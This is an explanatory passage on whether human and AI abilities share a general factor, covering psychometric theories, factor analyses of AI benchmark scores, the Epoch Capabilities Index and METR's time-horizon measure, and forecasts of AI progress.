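Here xᵢ is the level of the ability, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach alone. The sum runs over all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus some help from the others.

Suppose there are four abilities whose ceilings are unrelated but vary equally from person to person, and every M is 0.16. The equations then give a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of adult abilities, which produces the same table for a third time. If one person's ceiling for one ability rises by 10 points, that ability rises by 11.3 points and each of the others by 2.7.

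In this example, the abilities no longer level off once M reaches one third, because each gain then leads to at least as much further growth. The 2006 paper rules out such strong effects as unrealistic, since human abilities do level off. An intelligence explosion would require similar effects in machines, and correlations among people can't show whether machines could have them.

The best evidence for mutualism comes from testing the same people twice. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues gave vocabulary and reasoning tests to 785 people aged 14 to 24, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People who started with a higher score in either ability improved more in the other. A mutualism model fitted these changes much better than a model in which g drove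 both abilities. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

These studies didn't experimentally raise one ability to see whether the other followed, so something unmeasured, such as better teaching, might have helped improve both. They also cover just two abilities. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable in early childhood, when abilities have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his reasoning.

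### Overlapping processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory updates Thomson's idea with research on working memory. It replaces his unnamed elements with two kinds of mental process. Some are specific to one type of material, such as words or shapes. Others control attention, for instance by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and many different tests require them. In the theory, no single process is needed for every question, so g results from the overlap between the processes that different tests require.

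According to the theory, weak attention can also hold back other skills. People can make up for a weakness in one spatial process with another, but they can't make up for poor attention with spatial skill. Suppose a person's spatial processes are good enough for a puzzle 90% of the time and their attention is good enough 50% of the time. Their chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. Conway and colleagues admit they can't yet say exactly which attention processes are involved.

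### Evidence that g is more than an artefact

Different test batteries mostly produce the same general factor, which suggests that g doesn't depend on the quirks of particular tests. Krakauer cites work by Johnson and colleagues from 2004 in which the general factors from different batteries correlated above 0.95.

Scores on cognitive tests also predict later success at school and work, health, and length of life, according to de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020). Conway and colleagues list job performance and income among the outcomes that g predicts. These links would be hard to explain if the tests measured only skill at taking tests.

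But neither finding shows that g is a single cause. In Thomson's model, if each test uses half the elements, the total scores on two batteries of 20 tests would correlate at (20 × 0.5)/(1 + 19 × 0.5) = 0.95, because each battery samples nearly the whole pool of elements. The totals could also predict success at work if jobs use the same elements. Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to build a more intelligent system, though it may not matter to an employer choosing between applicants.

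### General, broad and narrow abilities

Tests can share a strong first component and still measure separate abilities. Suppose two of our four tests are verbal and two are spatial. The verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.7, as do the spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.4. The first component still accounts for 62.5% of the variance, but the share for the second component, which separates verbal from spatial skill, rises from 12.5% to 22.5%.

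The American psychologist Louis Thurstone found several such clusters, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and memory, and for a time they seemed to replace g. Jensen explains that this was largely because of Thurstone's method. When Thurstone allowed the clusters to correlate with each other, g reappeared in a factor analysis of the clusters themselves.

In a 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, John Carroll arranged the results in three levels. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad abilities are in the middle, and g is at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have acquired through learning. This hierarchy became part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took the categories for their definition of AGI. Conway and colleagues consider it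 an excellent map of how test scores correlate, but say that it doesn't explain how people think.

### From differences between people to a single mind

All these statistics describe differences within a population. A correlation depends only on how far each person is from the average, so if better schooling raised everyone's score on every test by 20 points, the correlations and the loadings on g would stay the same. We therefore can't use g to work out how high human ability could go, let alone whether an individual's ability could rise without limit.

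We also can't infer that raising one person's score on a test would raise all their other skills. Practice can improve a score considerably, but van der Maas and colleagues note that learning often transfers only weakly, and mostly to related abilities. A reader of dynomight's essay defended g by distinguishing it from the test score, which coaching can raise. The reader defined g as whatever improves performance on everything. This position is consistent, but it means we can't use coaching to test whether raising g improves every skill.

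A factor also doesn't reflect anything that everyone has in common. For example, understanding the instructions is essential to taking an IQ test, but nearly everyone who takes one can do it, so this ability contributes almost nothing to g. AI models differ from each other in size, training data and when they were built, so a general factor among models could have quite different causes from the one among people.

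## Statistical studies of AI benchmark scores: one factor or several

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can treat it as a mental test and AI models as the test-takers. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate the same correlations and factors that psychologists calculate from people's test scores.

The comparison with Spearman's schoolboys is imperfect because AI developers know the popular benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on them. Many models are also slightly altered copies of other models, so their scores are not independent.

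### The first studies

David Ilić looked for a general factor among language models in 2023 and continued the work with the psychologist Gilles Gignac. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), they took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests they used had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. They left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models had learned from their training data.

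Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, using results from 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small number of models.

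### One large factor in recent scores

Newer models show the same pattern as the 591 models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70%.

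In the most careful recent study, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis and reported the failures. The data come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Each row is a configuration, meaning one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on these.

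Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. Zhu also fitted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which excludes anything specific to a single benchmark. That share rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, so it depends a great deal on what counts as a separate model.

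Some of the agreement among these studies is between different analyses of similar data. Haznitrama and colleagues also took their scores from Artificial Analysis, and several other studies use versions of a single leaderboard of openly available models.

### Why studies disagree about the number of factors

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They note that two models with nearly the same rating on a popular leaderboard can differ widely on these factors.

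Did they find seven abilities that the other researchers missed? Partly they used a different rule for deciding when to stop. A table with 44 columns always has 44 principal components, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth keeping. Three common rules are:

- **Kaiser's rule** keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does.
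- **A variance threshold** keeps adding components until together they account for a chosen share, such as 85%.
- **Parallel analysis** keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with an 85% threshold. Kaiser's rule is lenient when there are few models per benchmark, because some random scores correlate by chance. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tasks, the largest eigenvalue would typically be above 3, so noise alone would easily pass the cutoff. This doesn't show that the eight factors are noise, but it means that finding eight isn't strong evidence of eight abilities. Maimon and colleagues say that they don't claim to have found the one correct number.

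The rules can give different answers for the same dataset. In Zhu's data, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor. The first component explains 79.4% of the variance and the second 7.6%, so a rule that requires 85% of the variance to be explained would keep two. A criterion that balances fit against complexity keeps four.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose | Factors |
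|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures specified in advance | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% threshold | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The number of factors to keep also depends on what they are used for. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, parallel analysis allows up to three factors, but two factors, or more than three, sometimes predict unseen scores better.

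### How the calendar can create a general factor

Newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything. This alone can produce a large general factor, even if the underlying skills are unrelated.

Suppose developers work on coding and translation separately. Models released in 2024 average 50 points on each skill, and an equal number released in 2025 average 54. Within each year, scores on each skill have a variance of 1, and a model that is good at coding is no more likely than others to be good at translation.

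The overall average is 52, so each year's average is 2 points away from it, and the variance between years is 2² = 4. Each skill therefore has a total variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The two skills share only the part that comes from the year, so their covariance is 4, and the correlation is

4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

The first component of twelve such skills would account for (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12, or 82%, of the variance. That is slightly more than Zhu found in real models, even though no two skills in the example are related within a year.

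Researchers can check for this by predicting each model's score from its release date, subtracting that prediction from the actual score, and analysing what is left. In the example, this would remove all the correlations. When Zhu did this with the real scores, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with either no drop or a very large one. Zhu had set a pass mark of 15 points for this test and reported that the result fell short by 0.1 points. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

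Krakauer did a similar calculation for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

So differences in release date inflate the general factor, but probably don't account for most of it. Even among models of the same age, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

Adjusting for time also removes some real progress because, as Zhu notes, later models have better data, algorithms and training. Forecasters care about that progress because it is how AI got better at so many things in a few years. But the correlation would be just as high whether one discovery had improved every skill or twelve teams had each improved a different one.

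### Model size

Models released on the same day can differ enormously in size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined how much of the general factor comes from differences in size, using data on 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task, from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

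That leaves much unexplained, but Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. A conventional analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. In Kearns's preferred model, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single factor seemed dominant.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the preferred model not only includes size but also rescales the scores to allow for their usual S-shaped rise, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the maximum. Kearns also fitted a version with the rescaling but without size, and its largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling therefore split the general factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the split. Size alone also predicted performance on a new task poorly, with about three times the error of Kearns's factors.

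Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible factor structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Kearns also used. A structure with a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark fitted the correlations worst. Hardy and colleagues prefer one with a general factor and an additional factor for each benchmark. They link roughly 40% of the variation in scores to model size and about 9% to who contributed the model. They warn that many entries are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few original models, so 4,000 entries carry much less information than 4,000 independently built models would.

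### Has the general factor become weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as AI companies began to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies introduced reasoning models.

The second figure comes from only four models. With so few, four unrelated benchmarks would by chance have a first component explaining roughly 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is almost uninformative. Krakauer calls this result descriptive. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any of the groups large enough to test.

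Better evidence for a decline comes from two earlier groups of seven models each, tested on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the year to March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. Each group covers a short period, so differences in release date can't explain much of the fall. Krakauer attributes it to companies adopting different designs and specialising in different skills.

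But the correlations would also fall if the models had become more alike. Suppose five benchmarks all measure one ability, and each adds random noise with a variance of 1. If the ability has a variance of 9 among the models, any two benchmarks correlate at 9/10 = 0.9, and the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. If the variance of the ability shrinks to 3, the correlation falls to 3/4 = 0.75 and the first component's share falls to 80%, although there is still only one ability. This may have happened here, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left models less room to differ.

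Krakauer also finds signs of a trade-off between abilities. After he subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that, apart from the general factor, progress in one ability comes at the expense of another.

Most of this follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores after removing it must add up to about zero, and if one remainder is high, the others must be low on average. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average pairwise correlation of exactly −1/4, very close to what Krakauer found. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic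 with writing short programs (0.53).

### "Claudiness"

The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in a broader set of benchmarks, the 39 that its Epoch Capabilities Index combines into one number per model. In the resulting analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly similar in size. Some models had no score on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

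The second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst had trouble naming this combination until a colleague recognized it as Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

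The name "Claudiness" comes from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on tasks that take many steps, and its models became very good at these without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author considers this a small piece of evidence that improvement in one area doesn't automatically spread to all the others.

### Two tests of whether economic benchmarks measure something different

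Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of professional documents and other work products, and another has models carry out banking procedures. A buyer might expect these four to measure something that a general score doesn't. Whether they do is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Zhu tried to answer it in two ways.

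The structural test is whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. They failed it, because parallel analysis kept only one factor after the adjustment for release date. When Zhu fitted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a test of hard coding tasks and a test of factual knowledge also loaded mainly on that factor, both more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" is not a very good name for the factor, if it is real.

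In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either the models' average scores or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. On a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, the factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so they contain some information that a single average loses.

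The tests disagree because one sets a high threshold for a new factor, which must be larger than anything likely to arise by chance in a sample of 96. The second eigenvalue was 0.91 and needed to exceed 1.57. A factor can fall well short of that threshold and still improve predictions slightly but consistently.

The predictive result is also fragile. It holds for linear methods, which add up the factors with suitable weights, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made smaller errors overall. The gain was also no greater for economic benchmarks than for the other eight, where it averaged 0.048, so the extra information seems to concern AI abilities in general and have little to do with paid work. Zhu also left the other three economic benchmarks available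 when predicting the fourth. Hiding all four at once would have been a harder test of whether academic benchmarks can substitute for them.

For most purposes, one number is a good summary of how models differ on these benchmarks, though several numbers are slightly better. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer improved one skill without working on the others.

### Why the scores rise and fall together

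Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

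**A shared mechanism** is the explanation closest to the deep world. Nearly all the models in these studies are built on the same type of neural network and start by learning to predict text. The best argument for this explanation is that early large language models, trained mainly to predict ordinary web text, began to beat systems that researchers had designed for particular language tasks. Nobody had developed the language models' abilities task by task, so those abilities must have had something in common. But a shared design can't by itself explain why some models are better than others. The mechanism must also work better in some models, for instance because they are larger.

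**Shared training data** could have a similar effect without any general ability. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A model that has absorbed more of this text will have learned more facts, programming tricks and kinds of puzzle, and each benchmark draws on some of them. This is very close to Godfrey Thomson's explanation of human test scores. As with people, the correlations alone don't show whether the cause is a shared pool of knowledge or a general ability. The difference matters when developers want a model to do something the text doesn't cover.

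**Scale** clearly contributes, since larger models tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. Kearns treats it as a distortion to remove, which makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics. But scale also supports the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, because developers can raise it, and doing so has improved many abilities together. The gains are uneven, however, and they diminish. Hardy and colleagues found that, after accounting for the general factor, progress from scaling on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another.

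In the contingent world, benchmark scores rise together because developers are **improving everything at once**. Developers spend heavily on specialised data and on practice environments for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if one improvement raised every ability. However, they might do this because training on many different tasks is the best way to raise a general ability. Claudiness also fits this explanation, but it is a small effect. If the explanation is right, AI can still become broadly capable, but only while developers keep paying for each improvement. An intelligence explosion would still be possible, because AI systems might eventually do much of the separate work themselves.

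**Similar benchmarks** could make abilities look more closely related than they are. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that can be written down, attempted by a model and scored easily. Zhu left the only image benchmark out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their single factor mainly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Testing more vision, physical skill or long-term memory might well produce a smaller general factor.

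These five explanations are compatible, and all probably contribute. The evidence rules out only the extreme views that abilities are independent and that a single number captures everything. The correlations remain after adjusting for date and size, but models with similar overall scores have different strengths.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with adapted versions of three psychological tests, including one where the player has to notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which favours a general ability. But one part of the set, a test of abstract patterns in pictures, correlated at only 0.09 with that average.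 Ten models are too few to settle the question, and the most direct experiment would be to train a model on one skill and measure the effect on others.

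## Single scales of AI capability and what their units mean

An average of benchmark scores can compare models that took the same tests, but it can't track AI progress for long. Older models get nearly everything wrong on a given benchmark, newer ones eventually get nearly everything right, and testers rarely go back to fill in missing scores. To plot several years of progress as one line, forecasters need a scale that can compare models with no tests in common. Most use either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models in points, or the time horizon, which rates them by a length of time.

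### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Every model has one capability, C. Every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula predicts that the model's score on the benchmark will be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, much weaker models score near zero, and much stronger ones score near 100%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and it is low for benchmarks that mix very easy questions with very hard ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) should score 23% and GPT-5 (2.65) should score 88%.

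Benchmarks can be put on one scale when some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and a newer model scores 88% on it but 12% on a hard benchmark. The latest model has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, the formula puts the newer model 2 units above the old one, and the hard benchmark 2 units above the newer model. The latest model's 50% score puts it level with the hard benchmark, so it is 4 units above the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

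The full calculation adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The newest benchmarks are hard to place because almost every model scores near zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

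They also say that one number can't fully describe a model, and that they assumed otherwise for simplicity. The prediction errors show some of the specialisation that Epoch AI called Claudiness.

The data don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its units. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the units by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (The published index uses a different rescaling.) GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but this doesn't make it 66% more capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

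The formula doesn't use release dates, yet the best models' capabilities rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI capability in a familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's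 estimate instead.

For each model, METR fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success. The numbers a and b describe the model. Suppose they are 4.2 and 0.6. The curve then gives these chances:

| Human time | 8 min | 32 min | 2 h 8 min | 8 h 32 min | 34 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

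At p = 0.5 the left side of the formula is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b = 7 and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the same curve gives this model a horizon of 26 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often think it means the AI can work unattended for that long. METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The people METR times also start without any background on the project, so their two hours are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the code.

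The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knows which tasks are in the first third can depend on the model for those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

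### The current doubling time

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster, but estimates of how much faster depend on the starting year and on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

| Trend since | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
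|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

A doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for the recent trend. The new tasks changed the result because they lowered GPT-4's horizon by more than a third and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them.

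Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

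The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) worried mainly that METR treats its human times as exact, although few people attempted each task and some failed. Plausible errors in those times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, if METR's contractors were all half as fast as typical experts, every horizon would come out twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

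### A forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted how long the best model's horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

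The forecast lasted less than two months. In February, METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised the estimate to over 100 hours.

The new measurement was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called it "extremely noisy." If horizons had kept doubling every six months, the record would have been nearly seven hours by then, which is also within the interval. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available.

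METR also had few long tasks. In January its set included 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and it had timed people on only five of them. Cotra therefore relied on other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

METR could not have checked the revised forecast with the same tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Horizons can also be estimated from a model's score on the Epoch index, which provides some indirect evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) cites such an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models on 1 September. Their 50% horizon would have been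 longer still, so the January median was almost certainly too low. But Naam disputes the figure, which comes from extending a conversion formula beyond its tested range.

Cotra also doubts that the unit still makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failed test, but they can split up a project that would take one person a month, and they nearly always split up one that would take years. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, yet most large software projects may be closer to a collection of smaller problems than they appear. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might be able to handle a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Either way, the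 step from 100 hours to 1,000 could be very different from the step from one hour to ten.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated how difficult each task is for AI, mainly from which models had solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

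The relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI was close to a straight line for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, much longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Suppose that the average difficulty is 5.0 for tasks of 3 minutes, 5.2 for tasks of 30 minutes and 7.0 for tasks of 5 hours. A model whose ability improves from 5.0 to 5.2 has made very little progress, but its horizon has grown tenfold. For another tenfold increase, its ability must improve by 1.8, nine times as much.

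Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all twelve measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same answers for the strongest models, so the finding matters more for the history of the trend than for its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

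Their method also gives each model an ability score, similar to its capability on the Epoch index. When they plotted these scores directly, with a suitable zero and unit, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons and matched them more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability whose labels in minutes are sometimes misleading.

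Nobody knows the shape of the relation for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect it to stay straight. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply after a modest improvement in models, while a steep stretch would make progress appear to stall even as models kept getting better.

In some fields, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found only a low correlation between the two for tasks about understanding videos, so a time horizon means little there. Even where the method works, a model's horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems and warns against treating the resulting horizons as fixed properties of a model. METR expects horizons to differ by several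 orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### What "twice as fast" means on an index

People looking for signs of an intelligence explosion often ask whether progress has sped up. For example, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a finding that, on an internal version of the Epoch index, capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

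A claim about how large one gain is relative to another doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is or on the size of its unit. If a model gains 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, the second gain is still twice the first after every score is multiplied by seven. But the claim does depend on the choice to measure progress in index points.

Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their capability scores into time horizons, which is e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. It fits the models they had reasonably well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose the best model's capability rises from 2.0 to 2.5 in one year and to 3.5 in the next. The same progress can then be expressed in three ways, the last of which uses the benchmark from earlier with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3:

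| Measure | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 times |
| Time horizon | 16 minutes | 1 h 44 min | 69 hours | 46 times |
| Benchmark score | 50% | 82% | 99% | About half |

All three rows rank the models in the same order, but progress doubled in one, exploded in another and slowed down in the third.

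Some choices of unit are easier to defend than others. Progress on the benchmark slowed only because the benchmark has a maximum score. Past progress on the index was roughly steady, so "twice as fast" can have a clear meaning: developers achieved in one year what would have taken two at the old pace. But this assumes that the old pace would have continued as a straight line in index points and not in some other unit. No measurement can confirm that, because nobody can observe the progress that would have happened without the speedup.

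The same problem affects Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which depends on comparing percentage gains in intelligence. "10% more intelligent" has no fixed meaning on the Epoch index, because moving the index's zero point changes the percentage. A time horizon can grow by 10%, but in the range that Nguyen and Fithian found to be flat, that growth might require almost no improvement in ability.

### How far a straight line can be extended

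Each step up the axis of METR's chart multiplies the horizon, so a straight line means that growth has been exponential. The trend gives forecasters good reason to expect the next few models to do longer software tasks than the current ones. In recent years they would have been wrong to predict that it would end, and Cotra's forecast was too low.

Small differences in slope lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the economics of software, extends the line to tasks that would take a person a 2,000-hour working year, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation. Reaching 2,000 hours from 12 hours in February 2026 takes about 7.4 doublings. That would happen in late 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, or in early 2030 with the long-run figure of 196 days.

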